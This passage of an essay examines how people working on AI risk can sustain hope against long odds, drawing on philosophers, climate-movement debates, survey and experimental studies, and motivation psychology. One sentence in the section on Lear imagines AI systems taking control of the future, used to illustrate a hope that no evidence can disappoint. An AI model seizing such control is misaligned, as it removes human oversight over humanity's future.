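That is true on the day she asks. After a year of not listening, she may still say she gives the project 10%, but that estimate is a year old, and she doesn't know what she would say if she looked again. A patient can do this because her doctor is following the test results. In research, the hopeful person often has to follow the results herself. If she doesn't, she will behave much like someone with one of Yudkowsky's comfortable improbabilities, even though she began by admitting that her assumption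 was unlikely.

Pettit compares hope to a plan. Someone who has made a plan follows it without reconsidering unless new evidence turns up. A researcher could likewise work for three months as if her project were promising, then review the evidence using her actual estimate of its chances.

Pettit's idea is most convincing where people depend on each other. Suppose each member of a group will do her part only if she expects the others to do theirs. If they all agree to act as if everyone will, they may make it true. Pettit thinks groups fall apart when their members return to their private doubts. This could easily happen to a campaign whose volunteers all privately give it a 3% chance.

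Still, this description of hope seems wrong in many cases. Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually treat the chance as bigger than it is, but think the actual chance is good enough to justify trying. Bess, for example, never acts as if half the patients in her trial will recover.

### Treating a small chance as permission

Martin's own account starts from that objection. She says a hopeful person takes the chance of the outcome as permission to count her desire for it as a reason for hopeful activities, such as daydreaming about it, looking forward to it or making plans around it. The hopeful person then counts her desire as such a reason, and would defend herself on those grounds if asked.

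According to Stonestreet's review of *How We Hope*, Martin judges the parts of hope by different standards. The estimate must fit the evidence, so Bess would be irrational if she raised her 1% to 10% to feel better. How she responds to the 1% is a practical question that depends on her other aims. If Bess needs to dwell on the possibility of a cure to hold her life together, and Alan needs the same energy to prepare for his death, neither is making a mistake.

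This avoids the risk of self-deception in Pettit's version, because nobody has to act on a false probability or ignore the evidence. A researcher who gives humanity a 5% chance could decide that this is enough to justify imagining her grandchildren and enjoying good results, but not neglecting a fallback plan.

The weakness here is that the researcher decides for herself how much hope is justified. One of her aims is to feel better, and Martin allows her to plan around success. If she does enough of that, she will be as unprepared for failure as Pettit's campaigner. The philosophers Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale think even Bess hopes too strongly. They say that what she hopes for is worth wanting, but that a 1% chance is too low to warrant so strong a hope. Rioux doubts that this is a separate fault, because strong hopes for unlikely things may seem wrong when they interfere with the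 person's other aims. The researcher can therefore check her own hope by asking what it has led her to neglect.

People also don't seem to choose their hopes as freely as Martin suggests. Stonestreet wonders what to make of Alan saying "I can't help hoping". Bovens describes a spectator at a car race who hopes to see a crash and is ashamed of it, so he hardly treats his desire as a good reason for anything. For a pessimist, being unable to hope is more worrying. *Hope and Agency* argues that nobody can hope at will, and that people can agree with every reason for hoping and still not hope. If so, telling Chris to treat his 1% as a licence may not help him. He has more control over what he does and what he pays attention to, which may be why writers such as Joanna Macy treat hope as a practice.

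### Václav Havel's certainty

Bovens, Pettit and Martin all tie hope to an outcome that might happen. Václav Havel, a Czech playwright and dissident who had spent years in prison under the Communist government, instead describes it as "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out". In the Havel Center's extract from *Disturbing the Peace*, which comes from interviews he gave in 1985 and 1986, he calls hope a state of mind rather than a state of the world, and says it is not a forecast. He also describes it as "an ability to work for something because it is good", and not just because it might succeed.

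The English translation appeared in the spring of 1990, after Communist rule had collapsed and Havel had become president. Its readers have always known that his side won, which may make the passage more persuasive than it would have been if he had died in prison.

By the standard account, what Havel describes isn't hope, because hope requires uncertainty and he speaks of certainty. The Aspen Institute's *Hope, Vaclav Havel* reads him as basing hope on the goodness of the cause. But most people would call it integrity when a person does what she thinks is right, whatever comes of it. A person with integrity could refuse to sign a false confession, then go home and wait for the police, without expecting any good to come of her refusal.

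Havel seems to want a little more than that. The word "just" leaves the chance of success as one reason among others, and he says this hope gives people the strength to keep trying new things, strength that the woman waiting for the police doesn't need. The philosophers Blöser and Stahl describe "fundamental" hopes, which can be rational because they are part of who a person is. Suppose a researcher would hardly recognise herself if she stopped hoping that humanity survives. She has a reason to keep that hope even if it doesn't make survival more likely. It is a real hope because the outcome is uncertain, and she keeps it partly out of integrity, which is mostly what Havel's passage describes.

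Havel's certainty is also easier to justify for some kinds of work than for others. Telling the truth about a dictatorship may make sense even if the dictatorship lasts forever, but it makes no sense to build a lie detector that can't detect lies, however good the cause. A researcher can be certain that it is worth trying to prevent extinction, but whether she should spend next year on a particular tool depends on whether the tool might work. If she is just as certain about the tool as about the cause, no result will persuade her to stop.

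Havel thought that hope has its deepest roots in something transcendental, though he said he couldn't tell anyone what it was. The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel, who also separated hope from particular outcomes, said this source was God. He described a sick man who hopes to be well by a certain date and may despair if he isn't. The man's hope is deeper if he realises that not everything would be lost without a cure. This is good advice for many patients, but it is harder to apply to human extinction, because someone without Marcel's faith would think that nearly everything was lost.

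### A good that nobody can describe yet

Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about people who lost nearly everything. Plenty Coups was a leader of the Crow, a Native American people whose life had centred on hunting and on war with other tribes. Once the Crow had to live on reservations, they could do neither. Lear suggests that they may also have lost the ability to say what living well would be, because their ideas of a good life referred to deeds that nobody could perform any more. Plenty Coups hoped that some new and good way of life would become possible for his people, though he couldn't imagine what it would be like.

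Plenty Coups couldn't describe the good outcome he hoped for, whereas Yudkowsky, whose preparation for a miracle may sound similar, knew what he wanted the miracle to achieve.

Martin discusses Plenty Coups too, and points out that events can't disappoint a hope like his. Plenty Coups had no picture of success, so nothing that happened could make it look less likely. Such a hope is a comfort after a catastrophe but could be dangerous before one. Someone could say that if AI systems take control of the future, something good will emerge that people can't yet conceive of, and no evidence would count decisively against this claim. Plenty Coups had already lost the old life, so he was not using his hope as a reason to let it go.

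Lear's hope also requires survivors. The Crow had to survive to live in a new way, and if AI kills everyone, no humans will be left to find a new way of living well. But people who survived with no say in their future would be in something like the position Lear describes, and so might people in a much milder future where AI does all the work they used to take pride in. A pessimist whose p(doom) includes outcomes like these can have radical hope about them.

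### The case against hope

Many philosophers have thought people would be better off with less hope. Seneca compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him, because both come from looking too far ahead. Spinoza thought hope made people superstitious. Nietzsche, retelling the myth of Pandora's box, called hope the worst of all evils because it prolongs human torment.

Schopenhauer's complaint that hope makes what we wish for look probable is the most serious one for a researcher. Bovens, who mostly defends hope, offers two explanations. People who imagine something vividly and often may confuse it with fact, as they do when they mistake stories they heard later for childhood memories. They also overgeneralise from cases where hope can help, such as jumping across a creek, to cases where it can't, such as the weather at Sunday's picnic. A researcher's hopes may improve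 her paper, and she can easily start to feel that they also make an AI company more likely to act on it.

Hope can also keep people from looking at important evidence. Bovens mentions someone who hopes that a mark on their skin is harmless and so doesn't have it checked. Similarly, a campaigner who enjoys picturing the day the treaty is signed may put off finding out whether any government has changed its position since last year.

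Hope can also make failure hurt more. People mind losing something they had more than never having had it. Bovens suggests that a cherished mental picture works like a possession, so people whose hopes fail feel robbed of something they never had. In a field where most projects fail, a hopeful person may feel this loss many times.

The usual reply is that a person can keep her attitude separate from her estimate. Andy and Red show that this is possible in principle, since they agree that the odds are one in a thousand but have different attitudes. Moellendorf, in *Hope and Reasons*, explains that a belief is supposed to match what is true, while a hope only has to match what is possible. Humbert-Droz and Vazard (2023), in *Imagining Out of Hope*, add that a well-founded hope limits what people imagine, so they can learn from what they imagine and use it in planning. On this view, someone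 with a justified hope for a treaty would imagine slow bargaining and quarrels over inspections rather than every government suddenly becoming wise.

Bovens agrees that people can hope and stay sober about the evidence, but he thinks hoping makes sobriety harder, just as a bowl of peanuts within reach makes self-control harder. That seems right, so Schopenhauer has identified a risk of hoping rather than something that always happens.

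Hope can still affect a person's decisions when she has estimated the odds correctly. In work on perseverance, Rioux argues that hopeful people who persist give more weight to the possibility of a very good outcome than to a fairly good outcome that is very probable. They can do this while judging every probability correctly. This may keep a researcher working on a long shot whether or not it deserves her time.

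A correct estimate of the odds doesn't make setbacks hurt less. A researcher who gave a vote a 5% chance of passing, and never became more confident than that, may still be miserable when it fails if she had let herself picture winning. Seneca would advise her to keep her mind on the present, but she can't do that while working to prevent a future disaster.

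## Hope as a practice in climate and AI movements

Some activists define hope by what a person does, because people can choose their actions even when they can't make themselves feel hopeful. By this definition, a researcher can hope even on days when she expects the worst. The best-known version appears in *Active Hope*, a 2012 book by Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism who ran workshops on despair during the nuclear arms race, and Chris Johnstone, who trains people in resilience.

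Macy and Johnstone's website, Active Hope, points out that people who commit themselves only when success seems fairly likely will do nothing when the chances look poor. Macy and Johnstone start from desire instead. They call hope passive when someone waits for others to bring about the outcome they want, and active when that person helps bring it about. They describe active hope as something people do rather than have, like gardening or tai chi.

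The practice has three steps:

1. Take in a clear view of the situation.
2. Decide what you hope for.
3. Take a step that moves you or the situation in that direction.

The clear view includes your own feelings. Extinction Rebellion's *Active Hope Sentence Starters*, a conversation exercise for the climate protest group's members, describes this step as "seeing what we see and feeling what we feel". According to Tricycle's *Buddhism and Ecology*, Macy thought people discover their love for the world by honouring their despair about it. Her workshops therefore let people grieve and don't try to cheer them up.

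People can hope for progress in a direction, or to live up to a value, as well as for a final result. A campaigner who gives an AI treaty a 3% chance might, without raising that estimate, hope that more legislators take the danger seriously this year, or that she tells them the truth even when it is unwelcome. She could then ask one of them for a meeting.

Macy and Johnstone advise people to let their intention guide them rather than weigh their chances, which is safer when carrying out a plan than when choosing one. The advice helps someone who would otherwise wait to feel hopeful and never start. But a campaigner could express the same intention by meeting a legislator or by blocking a road, and to choose between them she needs some idea of how likely each is to work.

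### Solnit's room to act

The American writer Rebecca Solnit argued in *Hope in the Dark* that nobody can foresee the future, and that this uncertainty leaves people "room to act". The book was first published in 2004, when the invasion of Iraq had discouraged many of her fellow activists. She objected to both optimism and despair because they give people an excuse not to act. Optimists think things will be fine without their help, and pessimists think nothing they do will help.

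Solnit also argued that people often can't see what their actions have achieved. One of her examples is a woman who protested against nuclear weapons outside the White House in the rain in the early 1960s and felt foolish. Years later she heard Benjamin Spock, a famous paediatrician who had become a leading campaigner against them, say that his turning point was seeing a small group of women protesting there in the rain.

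Uncertainty alone doesn't give people room to act. The result of a lottery is uncertain, but nobody can influence it by trying harder. Solnit's argument also depends on people's actions affecting the outcome, which she supports with stories of successful movements. These stories show that small actions sometimes matter, but not how often, because she went looking for successes.

This is still a good answer to a pessimist who has rounded a 5% chance of survival down to zero, but it is less helpful to one who accepts the 5% and finds it depressing. The protester in the rain also had years for her action to take effect, and some people working on AI doubt that they have that long.

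### The climate movement's quarrel over despair

Climate activists have argued for years about whether it helps to tell people that the fight is lost. In 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership in Britain, released the paper *Deep Adaptation* after an academic journal's reviewers had asked for major changes. He claimed that climate change would inevitably cause society to collapse in the near term. He wanted people to ask what they most wanted to keep, what they should let go of and what older ways of living they could bring back. He said his students had not become apathetic when he invited them to treat collapse as inevitable, as long as they could discuss it in a supportive setting.

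The novelist Jonathan Franzen made a milder case in a 2019 *New Yorker* essay, "What If We Stopped Pretending?" He thought people could no longer prevent a climate disaster, and that admitting this would free them to prepare for it and look after what they could still save. He still wanted emissions cut, but he put much of his own hope in smaller projects, such as a farm in California that gives work to homeless people.

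The climate scientist Michael Mann called this kind of message "doomism". In *The New Climate War* (2021) he argued that it misrepresents the science and leads to the same inaction as climate change denial, which suits fossil fuel companies. He thought Bendell's paper was pseudoscience.

Greta Thunberg is hard to place on either side. In January 2019 she told business and political leaders at Davos that she didn't want their hope. She wanted them to panic, and to act as if their house was on fire. She was refusing to let them use hope as a comfort. Yet her call to panic implies some hope, because people only rush to put out a fire if they think they can save something. In a talk the previous year she had said that people need action more than hope, and that hope is everywhere once they start to act, which is close to Macy's view.

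Mann and Bendell could both be right about motivation, because they wanted people to do different things. Someone who accepts that society will collapse may put her energy into growing vegetables and getting to know her neighbours, and give up campaigning against coal. Bendell would consider her engaged, although Mann would object that the campaign had lost a member.

### Degrees of warming and the lack of degrees of extinction

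Mann's best answer to despair is that climate harm is a matter of degree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2018 that the world would lose 70–90% of its coral reefs at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. Someone who expects the world to miss the 1.5°C target therefore has good reason to fight to limit warming to 1.6°C. Franzen disagreed mainly because he feared that warming would reinforce itself beyond about 2°C, and that in the long run it would hardly matter how far people had overshot that point.

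Most AI pessimists see the danger as all-or-nothing, which is true of extinction. A small reduction in its probability is still worth a great deal in expectation, but working for one feels different from climate work. A campaigner who gets one coal plant closed early has almost certainly prevented a little harm, while a safety researcher who has improved humanity's chances by a hundredth of a percentage point has most likely prevented none.

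Bendell's advice also transfers badly to AI, since nobody can adapt to extinction. His questions and Mann's answer make more sense for AI disasters that people would survive. Fraud, cyberattacks and the loss of people's say over their own lives can all be more or less severe, and the delay before the worst happens can be longer or shorter. But neither Bendell's consolation nor Mann's addresses a fear that is mainly of extinction.

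### What surveys can tell us

The climate movement has at least produced some evidence about hope, mostly from surveys. These can show that hopeful people do more, but not that hope is the reason.

The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala surveyed 723 teenagers and 381 young adults to find out whether hope about climate change goes with doing something about it or is only a sign of illusion. NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary for environmental educators, explains that she separated hope based on denying that the problem is serious from what she called constructive hope. Constructive hope came from seeing something encouraging in the situation, such as growing public awareness, from trusting technology and environmental organisations, and from believing that ordinary people's actions make a difference.

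In both groups, people with more constructive hope saved more energy at home, even after Ojala controlled for their values, knowledge and the influence of people around them. People with more denial-based hope saved less. But saving energy may make people hopeful, as Thunberg would expect, so the results don't show that giving people hope would lead them to save more energy.

A later survey of Swedish high-school students, *Hope in the Face of Climate Change*, found the same two kinds of hope. Students with constructive hope were more likely to say that their teachers respected negative feelings about social problems and talked about solutions. This finding fits Macy's practice of starting with despair and then moving beyond it, although hopeful students may think better of their teachers.

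*How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues, 2019) divided doubt in a similar way. The researchers first asked Americans who accepted that the world is warming what made them hopeful that people could reduce it. The most common answer, from 17% of those who replied, was that they weren't hopeful. The researchers turned the answers into statements and, in a second survey in December 2013, asked 1,310 people how much they agreed with each. They then compared people's agreement with their support for climate policies and their willingness to take actions such as signing petitions.

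| Kind of belief | Example | Correlation with policy support and willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to take individual action | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.30 to −0.44 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It's already too late to do anything | −0.30 to −0.44 |

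A person can therefore be gloomy about what others will do and still be somewhat more willing to act than average. The link between constructive hope and willingness to act was also stronger among people with more constructive doubt. An AI pessimist who thinks governments could stop dangerous projects but probably won't has this kind of doubt. A pessimist who thinks nobody can stop them any longer is closer to fatalism, even if both put p(doom) at 95%.

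The positive links are weak, however. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. The negative links are larger but harder to interpret, because someone who already dislikes climate policy may find it convenient to agree that nature will solve the problem. Marlon and colleagues also say they chose the label "false hope" partly because these beliefs were associated with less support and engagement, so we would expect false hope to look unhelpful.

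They also describe earlier interviews with people at a climate march. Some marchers were hopeful, some weren't but had come out of a sense of duty, and others said they became hopeful only when they arrived and saw how many people felt as they did. In a 2026 study, *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, many participants likewise said they drew hope from seeing others care and change their habits. A pessimist can look for this kind of company without first changing her mind.

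### What experiments have found

Experiments can separate cause from effect because researchers decide who gets which message. *Can you picture it* (Troy, 2025) summarises the dispute these experiments are meant to settle. Some scholars warn that frightening messages alone make climate change look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless. Others reply that people who lose sight of the threat become complacent.

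*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) found support for the worry about complacency. Global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. To test whether such good news would encourage people, Hornsey and Fielding gave 431 participants an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were less motivated to help reduce emissions. The optimistic message also didn't make them feel more able to do anything about the problem.

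This result compares two messages, so the hopeful one may have lowered motivation or the gloomy one may have raised it. It also concerns optimism more than hope as Macy means it, because participants read that things were improving, and nobody asked them to decide what they hoped for or take a step towards it. Still, it suggests that campaigners who announce every encouraging headline to keep their volunteers' spirits up could make them less motivated.

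The largest experiment makes the evidence harder to interpret. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Afterwards, everyone said whether they would use social media to share a fact about cutting emissions from food. They could then do a dull task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. For each page a participant finished, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a real tree planted.

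The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but it reduced the number of trees people earned. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who were initially sceptical or unsure about climate change.

So gloom may get people talking but make them less willing to work. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that frightened people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile. But they also found that the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, so people may have had less time left for the rest of the survey. Some of the reduction remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Gloom can't be the whole explanation, because people also planted fewer trees after writing a letter to a child about their efforts to protect the planet, or after reading an appeal to work together.

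No intervention increased tree planting in the main analysis, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a hopeful message would have done better. The trade-off between talking and doing may be avoidable, though. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), including Mann, tested 17 strategies on 7,624 American adults in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. They report that some strategies made people more willing to share information and to act, without the backfire seen in the 63-country experiment. But they measured intentions, which are easier to change than behavior.

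Another experiment compared hope and defeatism more directly. In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,039 Americans aged 14 to 18 to watch one of three videos, each under two minutes long and with the same 16-year-old actor. In the first, she described what she and others had done, such as persuading the mayor to add bike lanes. In the second, she said that nobody cared and that she didn't know what to do. In the third, she talked about a favourite book.

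Viewers of the hopeful video rated themselves more hopeful and more able to help. Asked for the first word that came to mind about climate change, they most often wrote "hope", while viewers of the defeatist video most often wrote "death". But the hopeful video didn't make viewers any more likely to say they would take action over the next six months. On the longer questionnaire that was the trial's main measure of hope, they scored no higher than viewers of the defeatist video. Both groups scored higher than people who watched the video about the book, but mainly because hope fell among those people.

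Hope may matter more for some kinds of work than for others. Sustainability Online's *Hope, not fear, can inspire creative problem-solving around sustainability, study suggests* reports on a study of almost 500 participants, some of whom watched either a hopeful or a fearful climate video before taking a creativity test. Safety research depends more on new ideas than on patience with a dull task, so the result is encouraging for someone who wants to stay hopeful, though the study needs to be replicated.

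The right mixture may also vary from person to person. In interviews for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people*, some participants with symptoms of depression thought fear would motivate people better, because a hopeful message would suggest things were already improving. Some without such symptoms preferred hope, and said that endless bad news made them wonder why they kept trying. These are only opinions about what works, but they are a reason not to assume that what sustains one colleague will sustain another.

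This evidence bears only indirectly on the complaint that Yudkowsky's dignity post demoralised its readers. The experiments make it plausible that a very gloomy message could increase talk and reduce effort. But the participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a survey, and someone who has already spent five years on AI safety might react differently. Even within environmental work, Park, Williams and Zurba (2020) noted that researchers had paid relatively little attention to whether hope encourages conservation workers to persist, which is the question closest to the pessimist's own.

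### Hope practices among people working on AI risk

Campaigns to pause AI development are the nearest equivalent to the climate movement's protests. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to make them safe. Its volunteers hold protests, run local groups and write to politicians. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter that PauseAI organised, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments.

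This closely resembles the three steps of Active Hope. The volunteers start from a grim view of the danger, say what they want and act on it with other people. They also get visible results, such as a signature or a meeting, while a researcher on a long technical project may go years without any. But a signature is only a step towards a treaty, and a campaign that counts signatures may start to pursue them for their own sake.

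Secular Solstice gatherings are closer to Macy's workshops. Raymond Arnold, who later helped run LessWrong, organised an early one in New York in 2011, and groups in other cities now hold their own each December. People sing and listen to speeches as the lights gradually go down. At the darkest point, a speaker may talk about death or the possible end of humanity. Then the lights return, and the last songs are about hope for a better future. People who usually discuss extinction as a probability can grieve over it together without having to claim that the odds have improved.

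The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in California, runs the Existential Hope project, which focuses on deciding what to hope for. The project interviews scientists and other thinkers about futures they would like to see, and encourages people to describe such futures in detail. The term "existential hope" comes from a 2015 report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who wanted a counterpart to existential risk. They borrowed "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better, to describe an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher.

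Like the daydreams Bovens defends, a picture of a wonderful future can prompt useful plans, but it can also become a pleasant substitute for carrying them out. Its effect depends largely on whether it comes with an honest forecast, because a researcher who hears only about wonderful futures may relax, as Hornsey and Fielding's participants did.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether any of these practices keeps people working on AI safety or improves their work. Attendance and signatures show that people take part, but not whether taking part helps. Even if Solstice regulars stayed in the field longer than their colleagues, the singing might not be the reason, because people who take part are probably more committed to begin with. A campaign could find out more by inviting a random half of its new volunteers to a workshop and counting how many in each half were still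 active six months later.

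## What psychology says about effort when success is unlikely

Psychologists have studied effort against long odds since the 1950s, mostly by giving students short tasks. They use the term "expectancy" for a person's estimate of how likely her effort is to bring success. Most theories of motivation predict that someone with a low expectancy will find it hard to work. Some remedies based on these theories would let a researcher raise her expectancy without changing her forecast for humanity.

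### Why long odds weaken effort

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, proposed that motivation is the product of three things. They are the person's motive (how much she enjoys that kind of success), her expectancy P, and the incentive (how attractive this particular success is). People are prouder of succeeding at difficult things, so he set the incentive at 1 − P. Motivation is then

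motive × P × (1 − P)

In Atkinson's model, the strength of motivation is a person's motive to succeed multiplied by p(1−p), where p is the chance of success. If the motive is 1, motivation is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.02 at 2%. It is just as weak at 98%, because people take little pride in doing something easy. The curve of probability against log-odds also has a slope of p(1−p), but the resemblance is only in form, because Atkinson was describing pride.

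Atkinson tested the idea by offering female college students a small prize for doing well at two 20-minute tasks. He varied the number of competitors and prizes, so that the stated chance of winning ran from 1 in 20 to 3 in 4. The students did best when the chance was in the middle of that range. Those with a strong motive to achieve did best at about 1 in 3, and Atkinson suggested this was because such people overestimate their chances.

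Other people mainly want to avoid the shame of failing. Atkinson assumed that failing is humiliating at an easy task but hardly embarrassing at a nearly impossible one. If so, we would expect people who fear failure to choose very easy or nearly hopeless tasks. In a ring-toss game, five-year-olds with a weak motive to achieve stood right next to the peg, or so far away that they had almost no chance, more often than those with a strong motive.

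Someone working on a problem she doesn't expect to solve might have been drawn to it partly because nobody could blame her for failing. In Atkinson's model, each new failure makes a hopeless task less threatening to such a person, so she has no reason to leave. She could test herself by imagining an equally useful project with a 50% chance of success and asking whether she would be reluctant to take it because failing would reflect badly on her.

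For people who want success more than they fear failure, the effect of a setback depends on how likely they thought success was at the start. A researcher who initially puts her chances at 80% should become more motivated after her first failures, because they bring her estimate closer to 50%. If she starts at 10%, she should lose motivation from the first failure onwards.

Atkinson meant his formula for situations where only achievement is at stake. It fits AI safety badly in one respect, because it implies that an easy way to save 8 billion people would have little value. Later expectancy-value models drop the link between difficulty and value, and multiply a person's expectancy of success by how much she values the outcome. For an outcome of fixed value, a 2% chance should then motivate her one twenty-fifth as much as a 50% chance. An enormous value could make up for the low chance, but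 people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake.

In 1964 the psychologist Victor Vroom divided expectancy into the chance that a person can do what she intends and the chance that doing it will bring the result she wants, which he called instrumentality. A researcher might be 80% sure that she can build a working lie detector for AI models but only 2.5% sure that it would then prevent a disaster, which gives her an overall chance of 2%. More technical training would hardly help her, since the main doubt is whether a company would act on the detector's warnings. She might do better to spend time with the people who would receive those warnings.

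These models are better at explaining a lack of motivation than at predicting what people do. Steel and König, in *Integrating Theories of Motivation*, cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which expectancy times value often predicted behaviour rather weakly, though it predicted intentions better. Vroom's division didn't improve the predictions, and may have made them worse, but it can still help someone work out why she is discouraged.

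### What delay adds

Steel and König thought the models did poorly partly because they left out time. Their temporal motivation theory, published in 2006, adds it:

motivation = (expectancy × value) / (Z + Γ × delay)

Γ is how impatient the person is, and Z is a constant that keeps the result from becoming infinite when the delay is zero.

Suppose Z is 1 and a researcher's Γ is 1 per year. She gives her project a 2% chance of producing, in ten years, an outcome she values at 100. An experiment she could finish in a month has a 60% chance of a result she values at 2. The project has the higher expected value, 2 compared with 1.2. But when each is divided by Z plus Γ times the delay, her motivation is 0.18 for the project and 1.11 for the experiment, about six times as high.

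In the full version of the theory, Steel and König also adjust the probabilities, because people tend to give small chances more weight than they deserve. By the typical figures Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, a 2% chance of winning money gets roughly the weight that an 8% chance should have. Those figures come from people who read a description of a gamble, so the extra weight may not help a pessimistic researcher. People who learn the odds by trying something repeatedly often give rare successes too little weight, and a researcher who has watched one project after another fail is learning that way.

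Theories about delay are usually tested on students because students have deadlines. *Only a matter of time* (Janson, 2024) uses log files of students' work to test temporal motivation theory. Researchers in this field expect motivation to change as an exam approaches. A student who puts off revising in October will probably start in the last week before the exam, but a safety researcher who believes that dangerously capable AI could arrive in two years or in fifteen has no known deadline to prompt them.

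### Why harder goals can bring out more effort

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory seems to contradict all this. In their 2002 review of 35 years of research, people with specific, difficult goals did better than people who had easy goals or were told to do their best. In one field study, logging truck drivers had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. Latham and a colleague gave them a goal of 94%, and after some months the loads reached about 90%.

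Locke and two co-authors explained the conflict in 1986 by comparing people with different goals separately from people with the same goal. Suppose three groups have a few minutes to list uses for a brick, with goals of 4, 8 and 16 uses. The group with a goal of 16 is the least confident of reaching it but lists the most uses, because its members are aiming higher. Within each group, more confident people list more uses. So a hard goal can increase effort even though it makes people less confident of success, but doubt about reaching that goal still hurts performance.

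Locke and Latham's finding depends on people being committed to the goal and able to make progress. In a 1984 experiment by Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon, as goals became harder, technicians and engineers did better if they accepted the goals and worse if they rejected them.

Someone who sets out to solve alignment may not meet either condition. Nobody knows how to solve it, so more effort in the same direction may not help, and she may lose her commitment once she thinks it can't be done. Partial success also counts in the brick task, where listing 12 uses with a goal of 16 is better than listing 4 with a goal of 4, but a researcher who gets three-quarters of the way to solving alignment may save nobody. A hard goal will probably serve her better if falling short of it is still useful. For example, she could aim to build a detector that catches every deceptive model, since one that catches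 most of them would still be useful.

### Goals within reach

A researcher can raise her expectancy honestly by choosing a nearer goal. She might restate hers like this:

| Goal | Her estimate of the chance | When she would know |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 5% | After many years, if ever |
| A company uses her lie detector to stop a dangerous model | 2% | In several years |
| Find out whether the detector responds to lies or only to the length of an answer | 90% | By the end of March |
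| Write 40 pairs of true and false answers of equal length | 95% | On Friday |

She still thinks humanity has a 5% chance. But on Friday she can succeed or fail at something, and she can tell which.

Steel and König give a worked example of how this might help. Someone has 90 days to finish a project and works on it only when it attracts her more than her usual distractions do. With a single deadline, she works only in the last 15 days. If she divides the project into three parts, each with its own deadline and each worth 80% as much to her as the whole, she works for 30 days.

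That example comes from a formula rather than observation, and the 80% is generous. By their formula, she would start on a part only if it felt worth more than 40% of the whole. A subgoal that feels trivial won't motivate her, however easy it is. Steel and König therefore expect that, past some point, dividing a goal further does more harm than good. They think impulsive people will do better with frequent, small goals, and people with a strong need for achievement with fewer, harder ones.

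The researcher's March goal is a learning goal: she is trying to find something out rather than reach a certain level of performance. She can meet it even if the detector turns out to be useless. Learning goals seem to suit tasks that people don't yet know how to do, which include much of alignment. In a business simulation by Latham and his colleagues, people who had to discover a certain number of strategies gained more market share than people who had a market-share target. Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman found that performance goals could hinder US Air Force trainees who were still learning a simulated air traffic control task, probably because thinking about the goal distracted them from the task.

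Weick (1984), in *Small Wins*, made a similar case for social problems. He argued that people who think of a problem as enormous have more to consider than they can handle, and become too agitated to think flexibly. He recommended looking for small wins, which he described as "controllable opportunities of modest size that produce visible results". In one example, gay rights campaigners persuaded the Library of Congress to stop classifying books about their movement under abnormal sexual relations. This changed little by itself, but Weick thought a series of such wins attracts allies and discourages opponents.

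The pattern in a series of small wins may become clear only afterwards, and he didn't claim that they lead step by step to a goal chosen in advance. This is a bigger problem for a technical project than for a social movement. A movement can usually benefit from more allies whatever it does next, but a researcher can improve a method several times and still have one that can't work.

The best-known evidence that progress lifts people's spirits comes from Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer's *The Progress Principle* (2011). They asked 238 people in 26 project teams at seven companies to fill in a diary form at the end of each working day, and collected nearly 12,000 entries. People reported progress on 76% of the days when their mood was best and setbacks on 13%. On the days when their mood was worst, they reported progress on 25% and setbacks on 67%. Even among events that had only a minor effect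 on a project, 28% had a major effect on how people felt about it.

The same people reported both their progress and their mood, so a good mood may have made an ordinary day seem productive or helped them work better. They were also working on commercial projects they could expect to finish. Still, the study is closer to a researcher's daily life than a ring-toss game is. It suggests that someone with a ten-year goal and nothing to finish before then is likely to have fewer good days than she could. She also has reason to expect bad ones, because Amabile and Kramer found that setbacks affected mood more strongly than progress did.

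### When the easier goal takes over

A near goal can also pull people away from the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose the researcher decides to raise her lie detector's score on a standard test from 80% to 95%. Each test question pairs a true answer with a false one, and the false answer is longer in 95 pairs out of 100. A detector that always labels the longer answer false will score 95%. She would reach her specific, difficult goal with a useless detector, which could only guess between answers of equal length and would be right half the time.

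She might not notice for years. Amabile and Kramer's participants reported their own sense of progress, and each rise in the score would have felt like progress to her. Subgoals can therefore make a useless project pleasant enough to continue. Temporal motivation theory also predicts strong motivation to raise the test score, because it is likely to rise, and soon, and other people will praise her for it.

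People may even misreport their results to reach a target. Maurice Schweitzer and two colleagues had students make words out of sets of letters and count their own scores. Students who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than those told to do their best, most of all if they had only just missed. A researcher who cares about human survival has less reason to cheat than a student in an experiment, but she has more ways to do it without admitting it to herself, such as dropping an awkward test case or choosing which of three runs to report.

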